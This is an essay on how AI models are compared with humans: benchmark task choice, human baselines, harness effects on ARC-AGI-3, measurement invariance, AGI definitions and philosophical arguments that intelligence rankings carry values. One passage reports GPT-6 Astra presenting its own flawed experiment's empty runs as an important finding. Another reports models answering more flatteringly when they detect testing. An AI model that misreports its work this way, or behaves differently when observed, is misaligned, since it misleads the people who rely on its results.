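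Benchmarks of paid work choose their tasks on other principles. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors. In one task, the model acts as a police firearms coordinator and writes a report on buying new rifles. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake, because AI affects some fields far more than others. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and covers eleven fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading.

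The research group Epoch AI built a benchmark from its own office work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on these tasks, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In the same month, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx. Both benchmarks test skilled work, but they sample different jobs and grade them differently, so the results don't contradict each other.

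Epoch's list also shows how a test can get harder without anyone intending to bias it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense if the purpose is to find out what is left to automate, but dropping the tasks that AI has mastered makes it look further from human level than it is. For example, if a model averages 65% on eleven tasks, adding a twelfth on which it scores 100% raises the average to about 68%.

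### The human baseline

"Humans can solve 100%" can mean several things. For the first version of ARC, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private test, and together they solved every task. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. This shows that some people can solve each task, but not that any one person could solve them all. If ten people tried each task and only two solved it, the group would score 100% and the average person 20%.

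ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a more informative human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels in its more favourable setup.

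Counting only the players who finished makes the baseline harder to beat. Suppose ten people try a level, four give up, and the others finish in 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions. The median among the finishers is 35. If giving up counts as worse than any finish, the median of all ten is 55. A system that needs 45 actions is then below human level under ARC Prize's rule, but above it if all ten players count.

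The pay may have had the opposite effect. Participants got $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. This gave them a reason to finish games but not to use few actions, and they might well have used fewer if they had been paid to.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses human baselines differently. It rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, then estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One obvious difficulty is that somebody has to spend a week on a week-long task to provide its human baseline.

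### Tools and memory

Microsoft's diagnosis studies show how much the human score depends on what people are allowed to consult. King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's AI system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the physicians were 21 American and British generalists, who got 19.9% right. They couldn't use textbooks, search engines or AI, and they couldn't ask colleagues or refer the patient to a specialist.

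In the 2026 version of the study, textbooks and web searches raised the physicians' score on these cases from 22% to 36%, which cut the system's lead from 61 percentage points to 47. On the more typical emergency cases, it led by 33 points. The system led under every condition, by margins too large to be explained by a lack of reference materials. But MAI-DxO is a panel of AI "doctors", while the physicians worked without colleagues to debate with. Testing a panel of specialists on the same cases would show how much of the remaining gap comes from this difference. A hospital might be more interested in how physicians do when they can use the system.

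For AI models, the equivalent of the textbook is the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

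| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model's scores vary widely with the harness. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different levels of effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the era of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, based on the higher score.

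OpenAI had already argued for these settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where it said it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved longstanding problems in mathematics, did so badly at the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after each action and that the model scored 7.8%. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

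Both sides have a point, because they are making different comparisons. Giving every model the same interface makes sense when comparing models from different companies. But when comparing a model with people, it seems odd to erase the model's reasoning after every move, since the people could remember why they had made their last one. However, the people had no scratch pad. ARC Prize also tried a harness in which Astra could write and run code, and for one maze game it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together. It now publishes scores from both the standard harness and the adapter.

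The successor models show the same pattern. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Fable 5.2 therefore leads by almost nine points when both models use the standard harness, but a chart that put 100% next to 79% would show Astra well ahead.

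### The scoring rule

Epoch AI graded each piece of work against a list of what it expects from a human employee. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the items on average. But Epoch would accept a piece of work only if it met every item, and Hong and colleagues say that all the tasks would have needed revision or been unacceptable. The models would therefore score zero if Epoch counted only tasks that were acceptable without revision.

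The items a model misses may also be the hard ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about the models. An employee who made that mistake would have wasted the experiment, even if they did everything else right, so the stricter rule is probably better for Epoch's purpose. The 65% is more informative for someone who wants a first draft to correct.

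Anyone who divides performance by cost, as in Goertzel's efficient measure, must also choose how to count a human player's cost. ARC Prize paid its players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It notes that most of this pays for people's time, and that electricity equivalent to the energy their brains used would cost about 0.067 cents a game. The payment is about 19,000 times the electricity cost.

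### Measurement invariance

A fair test can show that a model scored higher than people on certain tasks. To conclude that the model has more of the ability that the test measures in people, researchers also need measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing, on the same scale, in both populations. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations.

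In the usual statistical model, a test score is

x = ν + λW + ε,

where W is the ability, λ is the loading (how much the score rises with each unit of ability), ν is the score to expect from someone with an ability of zero, and ε is noise. Researchers estimate these numbers separately for each population and check whether they match. If the same abilities lie behind the same tests in both, the structure matches. If the loadings match too, a one-point difference in ability has the same effect in both populations. Comparing average scores requires matching values of ν as well. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) maintains that direct comparisons of people and models can't be interpreted until somebody has shown this last kind of match, or its equivalent for answers on a rating scale.

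An invented example shows why ν matters. A verbal reasoning test gives people scores of 20 + 5W, where W is ability, but gives language models 50 + 5W because their training data included many similar questions. A person with an ability of 8 scores 60, and a model with an ability of 4 scores 70. The test ranks the members of each group correctly, yet it puts the model above a person with twice its ability. Psychologists validated most tests using only people's scores, which cannot reveal this problem.

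The direct evidence that human tests can fail in this way comes mainly from questionnaires about personality and values. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study by Meyer and colleagues that gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Questionnaires often include statements worded in opposite directions, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree more with one kind tend to agree less with the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), but models that agree more with one kind also tend to agree more with the other (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with any statement, accounted for 81–90% of the variation among models and 9–16% among people, so differences between models' scores mostly reflected this bias rather than the traits the questionnaires were meant to measure.

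*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that loadings estimated from models' answers differed substantially from human ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) lists further failures: models refuse to answer about 30% of the time, their scores shift by 5–20% when the same question appears in another language, and their answers become more flattering as the models detect that they are being tested.

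It is less clear how far this applies to tests of ability. Agreeing with everything doesn't help solve a puzzle with one right answer. But training on similar questions does help, and a model may reach the answer in a way the test's designers never considered. Measurement invariance between people and models is therefore mostly unproven for ability tests, rather than disproved.

*GYROval* notes that some researchers consider full invariance an excessive requirement, and that one well-known index of human values fails it even when people in different countries are compared. A requirement that rules out comparing people with machines may therefore also rule out some comparisons between people. It also doesn't affect claims about the tasks themselves, such as the claim that MAI-DxO outscored the physicians, which is true whether or not the same ability lies behind its diagnoses and theirs.

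### Weights in "A Definition of AGI"

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, propose to measure AI systems by the abilities that human intelligence tests cover. They define AGI as an AI that thinks with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of Spearman's work and sorts the results of a century of mental tests into broad and narrow abilities. One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the AGI definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch, and builds its ten domains from the rest.

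Each domain is worth 10% of the total. The table gives the scores out of 10 for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The scores for an adult who left school early and the two alternative weightings at the bottom are made up.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Invented adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 2 |
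| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 27% | 57% | 64% |
| **Total with 20% for each of the top four domains** | 39% | 79% | 48% |
| **Total with 5% for each of the top four domains** | 21% | 46% | 72% |

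(In the last two rows, the other six domains share the remaining weight equally.)

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, even the narrower ones within the domains, so no positive weights could reverse their order. The comparison between GPT-5 and the invented adult depends on the weights. Equal weights put the adult slightly ahead, but an employer who cares mainly about knowledge, writing, mathematics and reasoning would put GPT-5 far ahead, and someone who needs a companion who can see, hear and remember would put the adult far ahead.

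Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. Weights within the domains differ. Induction, meaning working out a rule from examples, counts for 4% of the total, and planning for 1%.

The zero for memory storage depends on whether tools count as part of the system being tested. Neither model could permanently learn anything from a conversation, but developers can give a model a very long text to work from or let it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. OpenAI takes the opposite position on ARC-AGI-3, counting the software that helps a model keep track of a game as part of the system.

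Critics have also objected to adding up the domain scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system could earn 9 points for speed while scoring nothing for memory storage, and doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) challenges the ordinary average and proposes a score based on how well-balanced the abilities are. A simple way to penalise gaps is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score 0%, because each has a zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the basic criticism and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

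The same issue arises for more recent models in Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software company that chose by the overall score would pick the model that scores lower on software engineering.

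### Thresholds and the AGI clause

*A Definition of AGI* sets the threshold for AGI at a score of 100%. The weights don't affect whether a system reaches that threshold, because a weighted average can only be 100% if every part of it is. People who accept the tasks and the pass marks must therefore agree on whether a system has reached AGI, even if they disagree about how close GPT-5 came.

But few people would score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas. One of their sample questions is to find the value of k for which the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equals 1. Plenty of well-educated historians couldn't answer it, though nobody doubts that they have general intelligence.

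Economic definitions set the threshold by what a system can do for people. OpenAI has long defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the ARC scores don't establish whether Astra meets that standard. A more relevant test is the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human judges count a project as a success only if the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%.

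The definition of AGI once had large financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, because some of Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI reached AGI. Willison, a programmer who has traced the clause's history, quotes a report that tied AGI to systems capable of earning the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. The companies revised the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models made after AGI. By April 2026 Willison was calling the clause "now deceased", so the panel had no role when OpenAI proclaimed the AGI era that September.

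Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a measure of general intelligence because the iPhone has earned billions of dollars without being intelligent. The $100 billion threshold does not work as a description of intelligence, since the same model could pass it by charging more or miss it because a competitor gave a similar model away. It does have an advantage over most definitions of AGI in a contract, because accountants can check it. A panel of experts would settle who decides, but its members would still need a standard. They could agree about everything a system can do and still vote differently because one used Hendrycks's definition and another used OpenAI's.

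### Disputes about facts and disputes about measures

One way to tell whether people disagree about results or about what the results mean is to ask whether they would still disagree if they had all the results they wanted. OpenAI and ARC Prize don't dispute that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. They disagree about what the scores mean for AGI, and more runs of the same games wouldn't settle that. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and explicitly does not claim that Astra has reached it. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

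On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, the psychologist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, praised the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But he predicted that the model would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and would do best where answers are easy to check. Epoch's study the following month found that the models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. This finding supports Marcus's prediction and does not depend on how AGI is defined.

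Whether a benchmark predicts performance elsewhere is also a question of fact, and sometimes it doesn't. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index but 17 points apart on Epoch's work. The index failed to predict that gap, which matters to anyone using it to choose an assistant for a similar office. It might predict performance on other kinds of work, and further tests could show which.

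Measurement invariance is also a factual matter, but it is hard to investigate because it requires results from many models as well as many people. But the buyer of an AI system cannot determine by experiment how much long-term memory should count compared with mathematics, or whether police reports belong on a list of valuable work.

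## Whether a ranking by intelligence can be free of values, from 2020

A measure can depend on a purpose, as it must on the pragmatic view, and still be value-neutral. A chess club, for example, can pick its team by chess rating without any view about what is good for society. Deciding how much memory should count compared with mathematics need not be a moral choice either. Since 2020, however, several philosophers have argued that intelligence is different, and that any ranking by it involves moral, political or social judgements. They draw on history, the meaning of the word "intelligence", how researchers build tests, and an argument from the 1950s about evidence.

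### The history of the concept

The philosopher Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, asks what people have used the concept of intelligence for, rather than what intelligence is. His argument is roughly this:

1. Ruling groups have long used claims about mental ability to justify their power over others.
2. The word "intelligence" came into wide use as part of that practice, and the old associations still affect what people believe.
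3. "Intelligence" is therefore a value-laden term, whatever the merits of the science.

There is plenty of evidence for the first premise. Aristotle held that people who lack reason are slaves by nature, and that men have more reason than women. This argument had less influence in the centuries when Christians prized piety over cleverness and kings ruled by divine or inherited right. It regained influence from the seventeenth century, when European states wanted to justify conquest and slavery. Europeans could claim that colonised peoples were mentally inferior and therefore unfit to govern themselves or their land.

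Nineteenth-century scientists measured skulls in a failed attempt to support a ranking of races they already believed in. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" for improving the human stock by selective breeding, tried to show that people inherit mental ability. American psychologists in the eugenics movement then adopted Binet's test. One of them, Lewis Terman, predicted in 1916 that experiments would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". Another, Carl Brigham, used the army's test results to rank races in a 1923 book that contributed to stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

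An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is valid. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and that doesn't make correlations less accurate. Cave accepts this and says the history does not discredit psychometrics as a whole. It does affect how carefully people should check particular results. Terman announced what he expected to find before anyone had run the experiments, which is a good reason to check his data closely. But someone who finds no mistake can't reject the results because of Terman's politics.

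Cave is mainly interested in how this legacy affects debate about AI, and suggests five ways:

1. People overrate intelligence. Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in 2014 that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of it. Cave thinks this is false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent, including hard work and leadership.
2. Prizing intelligence so highly keeps some people out of the technology industry. An American study found that academic fields that emphasise brilliance have fewer women and African Americans.
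3. People have long associated intelligence with mastering nature, so they may expect AI to solve climate change and put off changing how they live.
4. People associate intelligence with the professions, so they worry about lawyers losing their jobs to AI and pay less attention to people who are already marginalised.
5. People associate intelligence with dominance, so they fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human, would enslave them.

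Cave offers these as lines of enquiry, and the evidence for them is uneven. Data support the second, though an association between prizing brilliance and having fewer women doesn't show which causes which. The fourth is partly out of date, since AI systems now do a good deal of professional work well and lawyers have more reason to worry than they did in 2020. The fifth may explain why some people are afraid, but whether they are right depends on what such a machine could and would do. All five concern how people react to claims about intelligence, so a ranking could be accurate and still have all of these effects.

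### Describing and praising at once

To call someone "open-minded" is to describe how they respond to new evidence and also to praise them for it. "Healthy" works in much the same way. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, argue that "intelligent" is also a thick concept, at least when people use it to say that one thing has more intelligence than another. (The question of whether there is intelligent life on other planets is about a kind of thing, not a rank.)

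The argument's first premise is that "more intelligent" praises as well as describes. Its second is that people rely on their values to decide which abilities such a concept covers. Someone who admires quick calculation and someone who admires tact may disagree about which abilities count as intelligence, even if they agree about who is quick and who is tactful. The conclusion is that a ranking by intelligence includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having.

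Some psychologists try to avoid the problem by replacing the everyday concept with g, the general factor in test scores, and using statistics to set its boundaries. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that g covers only the most general level of ability. Researchers still disagree about how many narrower abilities there are and what to call them, and they can't use statistics to decide which findings are important. This answer is fair, but it doesn't address the claim that one person has more g than another. That claim can be value-neutral as long as nobody reads it as praise, but most people will once someone translates it back into "more intelligent".

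The strongest reply comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who distinguished two kinds of value judgement in *The Structure of Science* (1961): estimating how far a thing meets a standard, and approving or disapproving of it. In his example, a physiologist who finds that an animal has too few red blood cells to count as normal is making the first kind of judgement. The physiologist may or may not go on to judge that anaemia is bad for the animal. Similarly, someone can call a swindler highly intelligent without approving of anything the swindler does.

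Nagel's distinction shows that a word's tone of praise doesn't have to affect the measurement. The distinction works best when people already agree on the standard, as physiologists roughly agree on a normal blood count. There is no such agreed standard for intelligence. But once someone has chosen a standard, whether a system meets it is a question of fact.

### Tasks, labels and totals

The third argument doesn't depend on the word "intelligent" at all. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li take it from feminist philosophy of science, which studies how social values get into research that looks neutral, and in particular from Elizabeth Anderson's work on IQ. Applied to AI benchmarks, it goes like this:

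1. Nobody can test a system on everything, so someone has to choose the tasks, the labels that count as right answers, and how to combine the scores.
2. The facts leave these choices open, and people make them according to what they want AI systems to do.
3. What AI systems ought to do is an ethical question.
4. Rankings based on benchmarks therefore rest on ethical values.

Two benchmarks for language models, SuperGLUE and HELM, show how tasks are chosen. SuperGLUE averages eight tasks into one score, which is meant to measure progress towards general-purpose language understanding. HELM uses tasks chosen for their importance in society, such as detecting abusive language, and presents the choice as contested and likely to be revised.

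Labels raise ethical questions more directly. A program that sorts photographs of people by gender can only be right or wrong relative to labels that people attached, after someone decided which genders to list. If such programs become common, people may change how they look to get the classification they want. The labels would then help produce the pattern they seemed to record. The right label for abusive language may differ between countries.

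A leaderboard with a single number makes it easy to choose a model, but its designers have to decide how much each quality counts against the others. If the number is average accuracy, a model that gains two points of accuracy and becomes much more abusive will move up. HELM reports several measures for each model, which makes the trade-off visible but a simple ranking harder to produce. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that no leaderboard is value-neutral.

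These choices can also affect which systems exist to be ranked. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite a finding that seven of eight tasks in GLUE, the forerunner of SuperGLUE, involved matching sequences. That may have favoured transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, over designs that got less money and attention. Nobody knows how well those other designs would do with the same investment.

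A critic can accept most of this and reply that values influence which question researchers ask but not what the answer is, just as a doctor's reason for taking a temperature doesn't change the reading. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li largely agree. They hold that once researchers have chosen the tasks and standards, they should judge the results only by what helps them find the truth. So both sides can say that, given these tasks and weights, which of two systems ranks higher is a matter of fact.

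Whether the choice of tasks is always an ethical one remains in dispute. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li define ethical values broadly, to include any view about "what outcomes are more or less worth bringing about", so even the chess club makes an ethical choice when it decides to pick a strong team. The conclusion then follows easily, but it amounts to little more than the claim that people build tests for reasons. On a narrower definition, the argument is strong when the task involves gender labels but weak when it is long division.

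### Predictive validity

Psychometricians reply more ambitiously that their tests predict outcomes outside the test, such as school results and health. Arthur Jensen thought a mental test was valid if it improved predictions of how well people would perform in some larger and more important sphere. Anyone can check such predictions, whatever their politics.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li make two objections. The first is that psychometricians choose to predict these outcomes because people value them. This is true, but it doesn't make the predictions less accurate. Someone who thinks exam grades are worthless can still accept that IQ predicts them. The choice of outcomes matters more when one test predicts grades better and another predicts health better, because somebody then has to decide which test is better.

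The second objection is that a test can help cause the outcomes it is used to predict. Suppose a school sends every pupil who scores above 100 to an academic stream with better teaching. Two pupils who would have learned equally well with the same teaching score 99 and 101. Five years later, the pupil who scored 101 has much better grades. The test appears to have predicted this difference, but the teaching caused it. Teachers' expectations could have a similar effect.

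This is a serious objection, but researchers can test it. They can compare pupils just above and just below the cut-off, or see how well scores predict results when neither the school nor the pupils know the scores. If the scores still predict well, the test has measured something that the school didn't create. That would be evidence of a real difference among people, though it wouldn't show that the difference is one of intelligence or that pupils with higher scores deserve a better education.

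### How much evidence is enough

The fourth argument, which philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk, is about when to accept a ranking. The philosopher Richard Rudner set it out in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough. The answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner concluded that because deciding how much evidence is enough is an ethical question, scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work.

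"This system performs at human level" is a hypothesis too. Let p be the probability that it is true. Let A be the cost of declaring it when it is false, and R the cost of withholding it when it is true. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and withholding has an expected cost of p × R. Declaring is therefore the better choice when

p > A ÷ (A + R).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, a probability over 50% is enough. If a false declaration is 99 times as bad, perhaps because a hospital would let the system treat patients unsupervised, the probability must exceed 99%.

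The consequences of mistakes also affect how much testing to do. Suppose human experts make a serious mistake in 1% of cases, and a system has made none so far. A system no better than the experts would get through 299 cases without a mistake slightly less than 5% of the time. Evaluators who will accept a 5% risk of being fooled in this way can stop there. If they will accept only a 0.1% risk, they need 688 cases without a mistake. They can't decide which risk to accept using statistics alone.

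Heather Douglas revived this argument in 2000. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes how philosophers had tried to protect science by letting values influence what scientists investigate, but not how they justify their conclusions. Rudner's argument makes values part of that justification. Douglas accepts that values may affect how much evidence people demand, but holds that wanting a hypothesis to be true is never evidence for it.

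Rudner knew the main objection, that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to accept or reject it. He replied that to report a probability of 60% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 60%, so scientists must still judge how much evidence is enough. This reply is not very convincing, because being 60% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's own confidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey added in 1956 that a single hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different consequences, so no one amount of evidence is enough for all of them.

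AI offers a clear example of Jeffrey's point. Suppose a bank and a security team agree on every fact about a system, and both think there is a 60% chance that it writes software as well as a professional. The bank should act as if it doesn't when deciding whether to let it work unsupervised. The security team should act as if it does when deciding whether to prepare for criminals who use it, even at a much lower probability.

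Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends a version of his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. An AI laboratory or government institute that announces "human-level" performance is in a similar position, because it has to put uncertain results into words that other people will act on. This makes the announcement value-laden, but whether the system performs at the stated level doesn't depend on how harmful a mistake would be.

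### Mixed claims and three rules

All four replies rely on keeping facts and values apart. The philosopher Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, doubts that scientists always can or should. She calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it is about a cause or a correlation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential (about what is good for a person), political or aesthetic judgement. "Long commutes lower well-being" is an example, since someone has to decide what well-being is before measuring it. Her examples are mostly about well-being, but if "intelligent" is a thick concept, "good schooling makes children more intelligent" is mixed too.

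Nagel's approach would turn mixed claims into conditional ones, which researchers can assert without endorsing the condition. A psychologist would say that if well-being is satisfaction with life, then long commutes lower it. An AI researcher would say that if intelligence is the plain average of these ten abilities, then GPT-5 is more intelligent than GPT-4.

Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to decide which conditionals to study. Following ordinary usage doesn't help, because people disagree. Covering every definition is impossible, because there are too many. Leaving the choice to philosophers or politicians wastes what scientists know. For example, developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to children's well-being partly because they had seen what happened to orphans in institutions. Value judgements also recur throughout a study, so scientists would have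 to keep going back to the philosophers or politicians.

This objection may be less damaging to AI benchmarks that publish a score for each task, since readers can apply their own weights. But it still partly applies, because readers can't add a task that nobody ran or change what counted as a right answer.

Alexandrova worries about two dangers. One is imposition, when scientists measure people's well-being by a standard that those people have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, when scientists don't notice that they have made a value judgement at all. A British Treasury economist once told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means". Her answer is to keep mixed claims and apply three rules:

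1. Find the value judgements in the methods and measures, and state them.
2. Check whether the result holds whichever side of the disagreement about values is right.
3. If it doesn't, consult the people concerned.

Applied to intelligence, the first rule would require the makers of a test to say why they included each ability and what they left out. The second would require them to check whether one model outranks another on every reasonable weighting of the abilities, as a model that dominates the other does. If the ranking depends on the weighting, the third rule applies. Her example for this rule is the British statistics office, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what its measure of national well-being should include. She proposes going further, with meetings where researchers, policy makers, scholars with different views and a sample of the people affected discuss the options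 and try to agree.

She admits that such meetings are expensive and might not work. They also can't show that the values people agree on are correct, but they can give people a reason to trust a measure that others will use on them. This is again objectivity of procedure, applied to how people choose the questions as well as how they mark the answers.

### Asking the public what AGI should be

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) examines a range of definitions of AGI and finds value judgements in each. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test that rewards making money, in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee, a test that includes the physical work many definitions leave out.

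Even choosing a common vocabulary involves value judgments. The 2023 framework *Levels of AGI* aims to provide a shared language for comparing models and measuring progress, but it excludes physical tasks without explaining why. It also aims to help people assess risks, and the best vocabulary for that might depend on which risks they think are most serious.

Another choice is whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing. Most definitions in AI follow Legg and Hutter in treating intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this definition favours machines that serve their designers' goals and can't question them. People with different values will disagree about whether a machine that could object to its instructions would be better or worse to live with.

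Instead of neutrality, they ask for three things. Researchers should judge intelligence in its social setting, including how a system works with other people and machines. The people AI will affect should help define what it is for. And the process should be democratic enough to be legitimate, meaning that those with power over the definitions can justify them to everyone else. They also apply the argument from inductive risk to definitions. They argue that if adopting a bad definition of AGI could do a lot of harm, social and political values should influence which definition people accept.

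Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think that being open about values is enough. They draw a comparison with international reports on climate change, where developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of one summary for policy makers. Publishing the reasons for each choice doesn't help much if only specialists can follow them. They suggest using elected representatives and citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of ordinary people discusses an issue to influence policy, rather than holding a referendum on every benchmark.

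This is a reasonable way to decide which machines to build, but less obviously a reasonable way to decide what "intelligence" means. A citizens' assembly could vote to include care work on the list of tasks, but the vote would not show whether a robot does it well. Assemblies in two countries might also choose different lists, and nobody could then compare their results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would reply that common standards have drawbacks too, because they make it easier for large institutions to ignore whatever the standards leave out.

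In a later paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list the presumption of value-neutrality among six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. They recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue several worthwhile goals by several methods, and include more disciplines and communities. This would leave little use for a single ranking by general intelligence. For example, a laboratory that wanted a better tutor for deaf children would need to know which system taught them best, but wouldn't need to know which was more intelligent overall.

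### Rank, worth and the right to rule

Aristotle argued that those with more reason should rule. Others have argued that more intelligent beings matter more. Many moral philosophers reject both arguments.

One reason to deny that worth follows intelligence is that many things that matter morally don't depend on it. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. Peter Singer developed this into the principle that equal interests deserve equal consideration. A more intelligent being may have some interests that others lack, such as finishing a proof, but its pain doesn't count for more.

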